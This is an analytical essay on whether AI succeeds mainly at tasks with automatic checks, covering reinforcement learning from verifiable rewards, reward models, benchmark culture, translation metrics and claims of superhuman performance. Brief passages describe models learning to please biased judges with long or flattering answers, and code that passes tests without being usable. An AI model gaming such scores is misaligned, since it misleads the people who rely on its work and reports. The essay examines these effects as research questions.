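Wei's verifier's law of 2025, which concerns checks that people set up for a system, lists five properties that make a task easier to train on. Wei finds four of them, including agreed answers and fast checks, in nearly all popular benchmarks. The fifth is that the check can rank solutions, not just pass or fail them. Most benchmarks lack this property, but developers can make up for it by averaging many pass-or-fail results. Wei argues that the properties help because neural networks learn most when they can make many adjustments, each based on a lot of information. He also thinks digital technology has progressed so much faster than work in the physical world because each trial takes less time.

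Checking an answer is most useful when it is much easier than finding one. A sudoku takes a while to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do, so checking proposed answers saves no effort, and fact-checking an essay can take longer than writing it.

Wei's main example is AlphaEvolve, a Google program that he describes as a clever form of guess-and-check. Machine learning researchers normally worry that a system will work only on the problems it was trained on. AlphaEvolve tackles one unsolved problem at a time, so its solution doesn't have to work on any other.

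Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, made a similar argument in November 2025. He said that a system can "practice" a task if the task is resettable, efficient and rewardable, meaning that the system can start again, make many attempts and receive an automatic score for each (quoted in Willison, 2025). On other tasks, he thinks a model has to rely on skills that carry over from its other training, or on imitation, which he considers weaker (copy of the essay on MarketNews). He expects progress to be fast on verifiable tasks and slower on creative and strategic ones.

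One of his examples of a verifiable goal is the time people spend watching videos. A company can measure this exactly and train a system to increase it, whether or not the viewers are better off.

In a February 2026 conversation at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc, *FIRESIDE CHAT*, 2026), Hassabis discussed scientific taste, the ability to recognise which questions are worth asking. Nobody has an answer key for this kind of work. He called scientific taste "probably the hardest thing for machines to be able to mimic" and thought they would need to run their own experiments to develop it.

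He also suggested a test for this kind of creativity. Researchers could train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it arrived at general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The result would be fairly clear, but only because physicists now know which theory succeeded, so researchers couldn't use the test to score a new theory today.

### Models trained on checked answers

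In 2025 AI companies applied these ideas on a large scale through *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards*. A model works on mathematics or programming problems, and a program rewards it for a correct final answer or for code that passes tests. Willison (2025) quotes Karpathy calling this the new major stage of training that year. Karpathy said that models spontaneously learned to break problems into intermediate steps and to go back and forth between approaches.

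Progress sped up around the time these models appeared. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability and judged each curve by how well it predicted later results. Progress had accelerated on three measures: an index of many benchmarks, a mathematics index, and the length of task that models can complete. Separate straight lines for models with and without the new reasoning training gave the best predictions. The reasoning models started higher and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

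The remaining measure, WeirdML, showed no acceleration, although a program scores it exactly. In WeirdML, a model has five chances to submit working code for an unusual machine learning problem, without outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers had not focused their training on this kind of task, but warns that it had only about a year of earlier data for comparison. If the suggestion is right, a clear score made little difference until developers trained on similar problems.

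Even for the other three measures, Epoch AI can't isolate the effect of automatic rewards. Over the same few months, developers also gave models more computing power for each answer, had them write out their reasoning, and worked specifically on improving their mathematics and programming. None of the four measures covers tasks that are hard to check, so models might have improved just as quickly at those.

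A small experiment by METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, compared an automatic score with human judgement on the same work. METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, 18 real tasks from two open-source software projects. The model's code passed all the human-written tests for a task 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of the submissions by hand and judged that none was ready to add to its project.

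Four of those 15 had passed the human-written tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to fix each one, about a third of the time the original programmers had spent on a typical task.

The model was evidently better at the work that a program could score, as Wei and Karpathy would expect. But METR also saw partial progress on documentation and code quality, and thought these might be improving just as fast from a lower starting point. The sample was tiny, the projects had unusually high standards, and current models are far stronger. The experiment is better evidence that tests can overstate a model's usefulness than that models can't learn skills the tests don't measure.

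### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics has the most reliable verifiers, and in 2026 AI systems used them to settle several famous problems. Some of the answers were easy to check without special software. According to *Verification Is the Real Capability* (highlearningrate, 2026), Levent Alpöge announced in July that Anthropic's model Fable had helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture of 1939.

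The conjecture is about functions that use only addition and multiplication to turn a list of numbers into another list of the same length. The Jacobian determinant describes how such a function stretches space around each point. According to the conjecture, if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another function of the same kind can reverse the first one. Fable's function meets that condition but gives the same output for at least two different inputs, so no function can reverse it. Checking this takes two calculations, and the example fits in a social media post.

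No such calculation could have settled VP ≠ VNP, a problem from the late 1970s about the limits of efficient computation. It concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. Their formulas differ only in some minus signs, but there is a fast way to calculate the determinant and nobody had found one for the permanent. A proof that none exists has to rule out every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs on 23 November 2026. Both have versions that Lean can check, according to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's blog.

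A search by thousands of AI agents would hardly be practical without automatic checking, because people could not read everything the agents wrote. In September 2026, for example, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Live Science reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours, or roughly a century of work for a single agent.

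A proof checker can't show where an idea came from, however. Live Science also reported that Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Alpöge. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, human insight contributed more to the result, and the search less, than it appears from the numbers.

These successes are strong evidence that a good verifier helps a capable system, but weaker evidence that the verifier made the problems solvable, because proof checkers had existed for decades. A program in 1990 could have generated random proofs and had a machine check them, but each attempt would have had so little chance of success that no feasible number of attempts would have helped. Models raised that chance by learning from centuries of human mathematics and then, probably, from rewards on easier problems.

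### Abilities that nobody scored

Language models had learned a great deal before developers began rewarding them for answers verified as correct. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which it announced in 2020, only to predict the next word, but the model could translate, answer questions and write passable news articles.

GPT-3's prediction error is itself an exact score, so GPT-3 doesn't show that AI can learn without one. But that score measures only how well the model predicts the next word. Knowing some French helps a model predict the next word of a French sentence, so it learns some French during training. People can therefore get an ability they want by training a model on a score for a different task.

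The order in which AI abilities appeared also fits poorly with the verifier's law. Chatbots could write a competent letter of complaint years before they could prove new theorems, although a machine can check a proof much more easily than a letter. The difficulty of the task and the amount of human writing to imitate evidently mattered too.

Developers can also build a score from people's opinions. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer. A second network, called a *reward model*, learns to give each answer a number *r* that predicts these choices. The usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is

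$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

The formula a reward model uses to predict which of two answers people will prefer has the same form as the Elo formula for chess, with answers in place of players. Once trained, the reward model can score millions of new answers without further human judgments. In 2022 OpenAI found that people preferred the answers of a model trained with a reward model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

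A more recent method uses written grading criteria. For a medical question, a doctor might specify that a good answer should ask about other medicines and mention symptoms that need urgent care. A language model scores each answer against the list, and the total becomes the reward. METR sees how well such AI judges can replace automatic tests on messier work as an important question. If they work well, the gap METR found between passing tests and satisfying reviewers may not last.

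Both methods rely on verifiers that can make mistakes. A judge's random mistakes tend to cancel out over a long training run, but consistent ones don't. If a judge prefers long or flattering answers, the model learns to produce them. In the conversation with Hassabis, the mathematician Govindan Rangarajan, who directs the Indian Institute of Science, said that training on human feedback "tends to average things out". He suggested having a model learn from one outstanding scientist, as an apprentice would.

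A reward based on human opinion is also limited by what people can judge, whereas the rules of Go determine the winner however well the program plays. People can often recognise a better answer than they could have written, so a model can learn to outdo its judges to some extent. But if the judges cannot tell which of two answers is better, their preferences no longer provide useful information. A clear metric is therefore probably more important for going well beyond the best human experts than for reaching ordinary competence.

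### OpenAI's uneven success rates

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gave figures on agents' performance in the company's own research work, on tasks that nobody had picked to suit a benchmark. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the agents succeeded without human help in an estimated 79% of cases when they monitored training runs for problems, but in 25% when they wrote code for running finished models and serving them to users. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, describes the weaker area as "core software engineering".

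If checkable tasks were easier for AI, we would at first expect the reverse. Programming is the standard example of a checkable task, because code either passes its tests or fails them, and a program can measure the code's speed. Monitoring a training run, by contrast, takes judgement about whether an odd reading matters.

But someone could just as reasonably rank the tasks the other way. Many training problems show up in a number, such as an error that suddenly rises. Code for serving a model has to be fast, give correct results on specialised chips and handle heavy demand, and a quick test may miss failures in any of these. Because both rankings are plausible, the two percentages can't confirm or refute the verifier's law. A proper test would have people rate how checkable each task is before seeing the success rates.

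The length of the tasks could also explain the difference, since monitoring may involve shorter ones. In October, agents completed 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Both rates had risen since March, from 23% and 13%, but OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they gave the agents to do.

Such comparisons may not get easier. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR assessment from the same week, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these abilities are also becoming harder to measure.

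### Data, computing power and commercial value

Problems with clear scores have often had other advantages, such as plentiful data, so it is difficult to credit the score alone for AI's success on them. The internet holds enormous amounts of code and worked mathematics, and AlphaFold learned from protein structures measured over decades. RNA structure prediction also has a blind test but far fewer known structures, and it has been much less successful.

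Computing power is harder to separate from checkability. A computer can play a game of Go or run a software test in moments, so more computing power allows more attempts. A drug trial may give an equally clear result but take years. Wei lists speed among his five properties of verifiable tasks, but someone who uses "verifiable" to mean only that the answer is clear would count speed as a separate cause.

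AI companies also have commercial reasons to work on programming, whether or not it is easy to check. Their customers pay for coding tools, and their own staff depend on them. EconoTimes reports that the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October at list prices. In answer to a hypothetical survey question, the median researcher said they would give up 30% of their team's computing power to keep the best coding agents. Karpathy came to accept that the choice of what to train on is a separate factor. In a 2026 interview summarised on MarketNews, he cited "training attention" as well as verifiability to explain why models are so much better at some tasks than others.

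To separate these causes, researchers would need to compare tasks that differ in how easily results can be checked but have similar data, computing power and investment. None of the evidence from 2025 and 2026 comes from such a comparison.

The ability to train AI on a clear score probably explains much of why it surpassed the best people at games, and part of why its progress in mathematics and programming sped up after 2024. It explains much less about when these advances happened. Go games had clear winners for centuries before a program could beat a champion. Chatbots also didn't need a task-specific score to become fluent writers. Researchers therefore had a good technical reason to prefer scored problems, but they were not forced to work on them.

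## Which research lost ground because it could not be scored?

The preference for scored problems left less money, fewer students and fewer conference places for other work. Koch and Peterson argue that AI research as a whole became narrower as a result. They call it a "monoculture", after the farming practice of growing a single crop, which can be very productive but leaves little variety. In their view, by 2021 the dominant approach was *deep learning*, the training of neural networks with many layers, and the main research strategy was to make the networks bigger.

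### Did benchmarks and deep learning crowd out the rest?

In their 2024 paper, Koch and Peterson argue that benchmarking prepared the field for deep learning. Researchers had learned to value accuracy above everything else, and large neural networks were the best way to achieve it. A revised version, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, describes a "symbiosis" in which benchmarking and deep learning strengthened each other. Benchmarks rewarded large networks for their accuracy. Because nobody could explain in detail how the networks reached their answers, reviewers had less besides scores to judge them by.

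Career incentives also played a part. If a record score gets a paper accepted, the safest plan is to take the current best system and improve it slightly. A principal scientist at Apple told Koch and Peterson that adding data and computing power was "the path of least resistance" because, unlike a new idea, it guaranteed some improvement.

To measure the narrowing, Koch and Peterson studied 90,000 papers published between 1993 and 2018 at 14 leading AI venues. They searched titles, abstracts and topic labels for keywords from five approaches, then used a statistical model to estimate how quickly papers on each appeared and when that rate changed. The rate for deep learning surged in 2013, the year after AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, while the rates for the other approaches stayed roughly flat.

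A method that produces the same number of papers each year loses share in a growing field. If it accounts for 100 papers a year while the field grows from 1,000 papers a year to 5,000, its share falls from 10% to 2%. Koch and Peterson reasonably count this as a decline in relevance. But a falling share doesn't show that deep learning drew researchers away from other methods, since many of the new authors may have entered the field because of deep learning.

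These data also can't show much about unscored research, because the rival methods were scored too. Support vector machines and Bayesian models competed with neural networks on the same benchmarks and lost ground when their scores fell behind. Koch and Peterson themselves describe the 1990s and 2000s as a varied period in which several families of methods did well. Benchmarks had coexisted with that variety for about 25 years, so they can't have been enough to end it.

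The clearer losses were in qualities that an accuracy score doesn't measure. Early machine learning papers often included *learning curves*, which plot accuracy against the number of training examples and show which method learns most from little data. Tables of accuracy largely replaced these plots. Theory lost standing too. In a 2017 speech accepting an award for a ten-year-old paper, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht recalled that the "rigor police" at the conference had kept them honest about what they could prove. They compared deep learning to alchemy. Yann LeCun replied that abandoning working methods because theory can't yet explain them is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you dropped them elsewhere.

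Linguists had a similar experience. In a 2022 essay, Church and Valia Kordoni describe a 2014 workshop in honour of Charles Fillmore, the founder of FrameNet, a hand-built database of the situations that words describe. People there worried that the main computational linguistics conference no longer wanted their kind of work. Some reviewers had begun to suggest that neural language models made such databases irrelevant. Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025), in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, complain of the field's "growing obsession" with tables of numbers. These accounts concern work that had no place on a leaderboard, but they come from people who regret the change and do not count the projects that ended.

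### Concentration on a few datasets

In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) measured a different kind of narrowing, in the datasets that researchers chose. They took papers from Papers With Code, a public catalogue of machine learning research, and grouped them by task, such as face recognition or translation. Their main analysis covered 26,691 papers and 133 tasks.

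For each task they calculated a *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure inequality of income. If there are *n* datasets and researchers use dataset *i* a total of *x<sub>i</sub>* times, the version corrected for small samples is

$$G = \frac{\sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|}{2(n-1)\sum_i x_i}$$

The Gini coefficient, *G*, is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they use only one. If a task has five datasets and 100 uses, with 68 going to one dataset and 8 to each of the others, *G* is 0.60. The median across tasks in 2020 was also 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of each task's community, Koch and colleagues estimated that the coefficient had risen by 0.113 since 2015. Among language tasks the trend was weaker, and its direction depended on the details of the statistical model.

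Researchers also borrowed datasets made for other purposes. In more than half of the task communities, borrowed datasets accounted for at least 57.8% of dataset uses. Only 7.49% of image-generation papers tested their systems on data designed for that task. Across the catalogue, datasets from twelve institutions, including Stanford, Google and Microsoft, accounted for over half of all uses.

Church and Kordoni point out that the catalogue covers speech, medicine, law and Asian research poorly, so the real concentration may be lower. In a later summary, *Reduced, Reused, and Recycled*, Koch (2023) stresses that the dangers of concentration, such as systems that fit a few unrepresentative datasets, are possible implications and not findings. Some concentration also helps researchers compare results. Every paper in the study used a dataset, so the study can't show how much research used none.

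Company benchmarks suggest that the range of subjects has narrowed. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) reports that many of the benchmarks AI companies highlight are presented as broad measures of knowledge or reasoning but mostly test science and technical subjects, especially mathematics.

### A rough score for translation

Translation, with its many acceptable answers, could easily have been left out of this system. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM proposed BLEU, a formula that counts the word sequences a machine translation shares with a human one, called the reference:

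$$\text{BLEU} = B \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}$$

Here *p*<sub>1</sub> is the share of single words in the machine's translation that appear in the reference, *p*<sub>2</sub> is the share of two-word sequences that do, and so on up to four words. *B* lowers the score if the translation is shorter than the reference, and is 1 otherwise. Without *B*, a program could score well by translating only the words it was likely to get right.

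Suppose the reference is "The committee rejected the plan on Monday". A program that writes "Sunday" instead of "Monday" matches 6 of 7 words, 5 of 6 pairs, 4 of 5 triples and 3 of 4 four-word sequences, and scores about 0.81 on BLEU. "On Monday the committee turned down the plan" is correct but scores 0 because it shares no three-word sequence with the reference. Researchers usually add up the counts over many sentences before computing the score, so these distortions partly cancel out.

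BLEU gave developers a score they could compute every hour, but it favored statistical systems. These assembled translations from word sequences in existing human translations, so their output tended to resemble the human translations that BLEU used as references. In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn showed that BLEU rated a system built on hand-written rules much lower than human judges did. They suggested that researchers might have dropped promising ideas because they didn't raise the BLEU score. This is unusually direct evidence of a metric's bias against a rival approach. But rule-based translation did not recover when human judges decided the rankings, so the bias probably sped up its decline without causing it.

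In the OECD chapter *Assessing Natural Language Processing*, Graham says the translation community came to treat human assessment as the most valid test because automatic metrics differ from human judgments in varying ways. A dispute in 2018 showed that human assessment has difficulties too.

### Has machine translation reached human level?

In March 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had reached "human parity" in translating Chinese news into English. Bilingual judges had scored individual sentences, and their scores for the system and for professional translators did not differ significantly.

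Two groups re-examined the claim within months. Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk asked professional translators to compare whole documents, and the translators preferred the human versions. Someone who reads one sentence at a time can't notice, for example, that the program has translated the same name in two different ways. Antonio Toral and colleagues found that about half of the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English, and such sentences tend to be simpler and easier to translate back. The human translators did better on text originally written in Chinese.

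Similar claims followed at WMT, the main annual translation competition. The organisers of the 2019 round urged "great caution", according to Church and Kordoni, because that year's results had not confirmed the previous year's findings of parity. Toral later repeated three of the 2019 comparisons under stricter conditions and confirmed only one claim, that the best system matched a human translator from English into German. Graham notes that professional translators differ greatly in quality, so even a program that beats one of them in a sound test has not beaten translators in general.

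Systems have improved a great deal since then. WMT (2025) says that general translation between widely used languages is of "nearly human quality", but that specialised scientific, financial and legal texts are still far from solved. Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) subtitled their *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* "Time to Stop Evaluating on ...". For that round, they chose more complex texts, supplied them as whole documents and had professional annotators judge the results.

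Developers now also use language models as judges. In *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task*, Wu, Troshin and colleagues (2026) had a model write several translations of each passage. Other models compared each translation with every other and voted for the best. This gives developers a score without a reference translation. But *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic rankings may favour systems that use similar automatic methods to choose their output, and that year's official ranking relied on human judges.

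Machine translation approached human quality without a precise metric. A rough score for daily work and regular human checks were apparently enough, given plenty of training text.

### Debates and common sense

IBM's Project Debater, which began in 2012, gave speeches for or against a motion and answered a human opponent. In February 2019 it debated the champion debater Harish Natarajan in San Francisco, arguing that governments should subsidise preschools. The audience voted before and after, and the winner was the side that changed more minds. Support for the subsidies fell from 79% to 62% and opposition rose from 13% to 30%, so Natarajan won. But 58% of the audience said they had learned more about the subject from the machine, while 20% said they had learned more from Natarajan.

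The result was exact but hard to interpret. The machine began with 79% support, so it could gain at most 21 percentage points, while Natarajan could gain 87. A different motion might have produced a different winner. Developers also can't gather an audience to test every change to their code. IBM's researchers dealt with this by dividing debate into smaller tasks, such as finding claims and evidence in newspaper articles, for which people could label correct answers. They published many of the labelled examples as datasets. Research on debate therefore continued, but largely on the parts that a program could score.

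Research on AI as an assistant is also hard to score, because a proper test needs people. Graham suggests measuring how much time a system saves workers on a task, which takes far more effort than running a benchmark. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues object in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (2026) that the usual tests focus on superhuman performance by systems working alone.

Cyc went much longer without a suitable test. Douglas Lenat started the project in 1984 to give computers common sense. His staff wrote down in formal logic what everybody knows, for example that people stay dead once they die. Over four decades they entered millions of these statements, but a higher count did not prove that the system understood more. Researchers had no agreed test of common sense, and Lenat's company kept much of Cyc private, so outsiders could seldom check its progress. In the early 2000s Cyc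 and two other systems were given questions from an advanced school chemistry exam, but these tested chemistry that the teams had entered for the purpose.

In 2011 Hector Levesque proposed a clear test of common sense, the Winograd Schema Challenge, in which a program has to work out what a pronoun refers to. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it's too big", "it" refers to the trophy, but if "big" is changed to "small", "it" refers to the suitcase. The best entry in a 2016 contest got 58% right, not far above guessing. By 2019 neural language models that had learned from ordinary text, rather than from hand-written facts, were scoring about 90%.

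The lack of a test probably both helped Cyc survive and reduced its influence. Its supporters could keep saying that it needed more knowledge, and there was no score to prove them wrong. The later results suggest that an earlier test would have counted against it. However, many researchers doubt that the language models used common sense to solve the challenge, so the test may have been a poor measure of what Lenat wanted.

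### Poor results or unsuitable chips?

Some approaches may have faded simply because they worked badly. Expert systems failed in commercial use, where customers could see the problems without a benchmark. But an approach can also work badly because it lacks suitable equipment. In *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), Sara Hooker, then at Google, argued that an idea may win because it suits the chips and software of its time, even if it is no better than the alternatives.

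Neural networks are Hooker's main example. Most of their computation is multiplying large grids of numbers. Ordinary processors did this slowly, while graphics processors, designed for video games, could do many of the calculations at once. She mentions a 2012 Google experiment that needed 16,000 processor cores to train a network to recognise cats. A year later, other researchers managed a similar task with two ordinary cores and four graphics processors.

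The same explanation fits translation. *Position* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers had tried neural translation by 1997, but statistical systems scored higher on the benchmarks until about 2014. Neural systems needed computing power, data and training methods that did not yet exist. They also had to match statistical systems that researchers had been tuning for years.

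Hooker's explanation and Koch and Peterson's can both be true. Most leaderboards report accuracy but not how much computing was used, so methods that can use more chips have an advantage. Koch and Peterson say that the older methods could not make as much use of graphics processors or huge datasets. If conferences had ranked systems by accuracy for a fixed amount of computing, those methods might have stayed competitive for longer.

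Hardware explains less about why Cyc and expert systems lost ground. Both belong to symbolic AI, which represents knowledge as explicit facts and rules. In the 1980s, several companies sold computers designed for symbolic AI's main programming language, Lisp. But faster machines did not fill the gaps in the rules, which people still had to write by hand.

### Should some research be exempt from scores?

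Defenders of benchmarks can point to the speech contests of 1987 and 1988, which settled a long dispute about methods, at least for transcription. Donoho and Hardt credit shared tests with much of the field's later progress. Koch and Peterson acknowledge that the gains reached ordinary users through search engines, medical image analysis and systems that write and converse. They note that the field moved closer to its founders' dream of general AI by working on commercial tasks, but decline to judge whether a monoculture is better or worse than open-ended research.

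Lotfi and colleagues accept most of this, but they are concerned about ideas whose value appears only later, in another use. They borrow the biological term *exaptation*, which describes a feature that evolved for one purpose and later served another, as when some jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became middle ear bones. People can only find a second use for an idea if somebody keeps working on it in the meantime. They quote Recht, who defends benchmarks, as saying that machine learning pursues goals where hill climbing is possible and "ignores those where it isn't".

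They think the danger is greatest in research on making AI safe, understandable and consistent with human values. People disagree about what counts as a safe system and have to work it out through debate, whereas the rules of Go are set before the game begins. A benchmark adopted too early could direct everyone towards the first definition that somebody managed to measure.

They propose several changes:

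- Conferences would rank papers in parallel, for example once by benchmark results and once by novelty, and accept the best from each ranking.
- Organisers would choose partly at random among papers of nearly equal quality, because reviewers' judgements are unreliable.
- Funders would support unusual work for a limited time and later check what became of it.
- Reviewers would treat strong disagreement about a paper as a possible sign of originality.

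Their historical examples give mixed support. The LSTM, a type of neural network published in 1997, attracted little interest for years and later powered voice assistants, but it survived without special protection. The attention mechanism, a technique behind today's language models, came from translation research, where its inventors used BLEU scores to show that it worked. WordNet might have been a better example, because a leaderboard in the 1980s would have given nobody a reason to build it. Its creators compiled this dictionary-like database by hand to study how people organise words, and Fei-Fei Li later took ImageNet's categories from it.

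Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the ideas that disappeared, and that they can't tell neglected good work from work that deserves its neglect. They compare the problem to conservation, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. Funding neglected work therefore risks backing poor research, a risk ARPA took with its early grants to a small circle of researchers. A time limit on funding would reduce that risk. Following up the funded projects could also supply evidence that is now missing. If a conference recorded which papers it accepted for novelty alone, researchers could check ten years later how many had proved useful and compare them with papers accepted for their benchmark scores.

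## How far did the choice of problems shape the list of superhuman successes?

People often cite a list of AI projects that beat human experts, from backgammon to the Riemann hypothesis, as evidence of what AI is good at. Nobody kept a systematic record of the projects that failed or faded away. The strength of the evidence depends on how achievements get onto the list.

### Fifteen claims

The table contains fifteen claims that an AI system matched or beat human experts. To qualify, a claim had to concern a defined task, specify the people or tools the system competed against, and be well known from research papers, lectures or news reports. The table includes speech, weather, medicine, event forecasting and persuasion partly so that games don't fill most of the rows.

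| Task, system and year | Metric | Did the metric already exist? | Human comparison | Disputed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backgammon, TD-Gammon (1993) | Points per game | Yes | A former world champion, over 40 games | Partly: it narrowly lost, and 40 games are few |
| Chess, Deep Blue (1997) | Match score | Yes | The world champion, over six games | No, though the match was short |
| *Jeopardy!*, Watson (2011) | Prize money | Yes | Two of the best players | Partly: it was very fast on the buzzer |
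| Labelling photographs, several systems (2015) | Top-5 error on ImageNet | Yes | Mainly one trained volunteer | Yes |
| Go, AlphaGo (2016) | Games won | Yes | Lee Sedol, winner of 18 world titles | No |
| Telephone speech, Microsoft (2016) | Word error rate | Yes | Professional transcribers | Yes |
| Two-player poker, Libratus (2017) | Chips won | Yes | Four top professionals, over 120,000 hands | No |
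| News translation, Microsoft (2018) | Judges' ratings of sentences | Yes | Professional translators | Yes |
| Eye disease, DeepMind (2018) | Errors in deciding how urgently to refer patients | Partly | Eight eye-care experts | Partly: the best experts did as well when they had more information |
| Protein structure, AlphaFold 2 (2020) | GDT_TS | Yes | Specialists using their best software | No |
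| Language tests, several systems (2021) | Average score on SuperGLUE | Yes | Mostly paid online workers | Yes |
| Weather, GraphCast (2023) | Forecast error | Yes | None: its rival was a physics-based program | No, but the rival was not a person |
| Forecasting events, FiveThirtyNine (2024) | Accuracy of forecasts | Yes | The crowd on a forecasting website | Yes |
| Persuasion, several chatbots (2026) | Change in opinion | Yes | Champion debaters and professional fundraisers | Not so far, but it covers only text chats with strangers |
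| Riemann hypothesis, Claude (2026) | A proof checker's verdict | Yes | Every mathematician since 1859 | No |

This rule favours scored tasks because it is hard to compare a system with experts without some metric. The table also leaves out failures, and someone else could reasonably choose a different fifteen claims, so it is a better guide to AI's reputation than to its abilities.

In fourteen of the fifteen cases, the metric existed before the attempt. The rule would have included systems judged by a new metric that their developers invented, but hardly any of the best-known claims relied on one. Even the eye disease researchers, who put together their own test, used ordinary error rates.

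"Superhuman" is a loose description of some of these results. GraphCast, a Google DeepMind program, had smaller errors than the leading physics-based weather program on about 90% of the quantities tested. No human forecaster took part in the comparison, and none could calculate the winds and temperatures of the whole planet by hand.

People who forecast elections and wars have had an exact metric, the *Brier score*, since 1950. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. In 2024 the developers of a bot called FiveThirtyNine described it as superhuman because it had slightly outperformed the crowd on the forecasting website Metaculus. Critics replied that the test used past events, so hints of the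 outcomes could have leaked into the bot's searches, a problem that CASP's blind tests avoid.

### Exact scores, uncertain human baselines

Critics disputed claims of superhuman performance on photograph, speech and language tests, even though these tests had exact metrics. They accepted the programs' scores but questioned the human scores used for comparison. On ImageNet, for example, the commonly cited human error rate of 5.1% came mostly from one person, Andrej Karpathy, who had trained himself on the categories.

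In *Speech recognition by machines and humans*, Lippmann (1997) described how much a human error rate depends on how researchers measure it. In one experiment, 26 listeners wrote down strings of spoken digits from degraded recordings and earned a bonus for making fewer mistakes. On average they got 0.105% of the strings wrong, but a majority vote among three listeners reduced the error rate to 0.01%. The best program of the time got 0.72% wrong on the same collection of digits, so people were ahead by either measure.

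The choice of human baseline mattered more once programs had nearly caught up with people. Lippmann's review implies that careful transcribers got fewer than 4% of the words wrong in telephone conversations. In 2016 Microsoft announced that its program had matched professional transcribers on such conversations, reporting an error rate of 5.9% for both. IBM then measured the human rate at 5.1%, so Microsoft's program had matched people only by Microsoft's own baseline.

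The human baselines for language tests were weaker still. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) examined SuperGLUE, a set of ten tasks on which the best systems had overtaken the average human score. On almost every task, the systems answered all the questions while people answered only a sample, which for one task was 3% of the test. Another task paid people about $3.60 an hour. On a third, which gave two options for each answer, people got 18.2% wrong, which suggests some of them weren't trying very hard.

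Declerck and colleagues also found mistakes in SuperGLUE's answer key. A system can pick up misleading patterns from the training data and give the expected answer, while a person who reasons properly is marked wrong.

The result of even a fair comparison may not hold outside the test. In 2022, Church and Kordoni asked why captions on YouTube and Zoom contained so many errors if machines transcribed speech better than people. A chess match avoids most of these difficulties because the expert and the machine play each other directly.

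### Four steps onto the list

A superhuman success has to pass through four steps before it gets onto the list:

- *Attempted*: someone makes a serious effort to build a system for the task.
- *Achieved*: the system really does outperform the experts.
- *Certified*: a test convinces outsiders that it does.
- *Cited*: people repeat the result as an example of what AI can do.

Many certified results are rarely cited. In August 1997, three months after Deep Blue's victory, a program called Logistello beat the world Othello champion six games to nil. Its win was far more one-sided than Deep Blue's, but few people outside the field have heard of it. Nobody cites pocket calculators either, though they are better at arithmetic than any human.

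If there are *N* fields of a certain kind, the number that reach the list is

$$L = N \times a \times s \times c \times r$$

where *a* is the share of fields that researchers attempt, *s* is the share of attempts that succeed, *c* is the share of successes that someone certifies, and *r* is the share of certified successes that people cite. A crisp success metric can increase each of these shares, through attention, trainability, visibility and publicity in turn. The list shows only the product, *L*.

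### Two worlds with the same list

Suppose there are 100 fields of skilled work, of which 20 have a clear success metric and 80 don't, and people cite every certified success. Two possible worlds, A and B, differ only in what happens to attempts in the 80 fields without a metric.

| | Scorable fields, both worlds | Unscored fields, world A | Unscored fields, world B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields | 20 | 80 | 80 |
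| Attempted | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Achieved | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Certified and cited | 5 | 1 | 1 |

In both worlds, the list has five scorable successes and one unscored success. It includes 25% of the scorable fields but only 1.25% of the unscored fields, a twentyfold difference. A reader could easily conclude from this that AI is far better suited to scorable work.

Researchers attempted half of the scorable fields but only a tenth of the unscored ones, which explains a factor of five of the gap in both worlds. The remaining factor of four has a different cause in each. In world A, half of all attempts succeed in both kinds of field, but three of the four unscored successes go unrecognised. In world B, every success is recognised, but unscored work is harder, and only one in eight attempts succeeds.

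Better tests of the eight existing systems would show which world researchers are in, because they would find three more successes in world A and none in world B. Attempting more unscored fields would not help. If researchers attempted 40 and the other rates stayed the same, world A would have 20 successes and world B would have five, but only five would be certified in each, so the lists would still be identical.

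Two kinds of evidence can help show how far the choice of problems shaped the list. When AI systems fail at a problem that is easy to score, the failure is some evidence that the problem is hard, because a success would have been noticed. And when researchers test existing systems in a field that nobody had scored well, they may find successes that had gone unnoticed.

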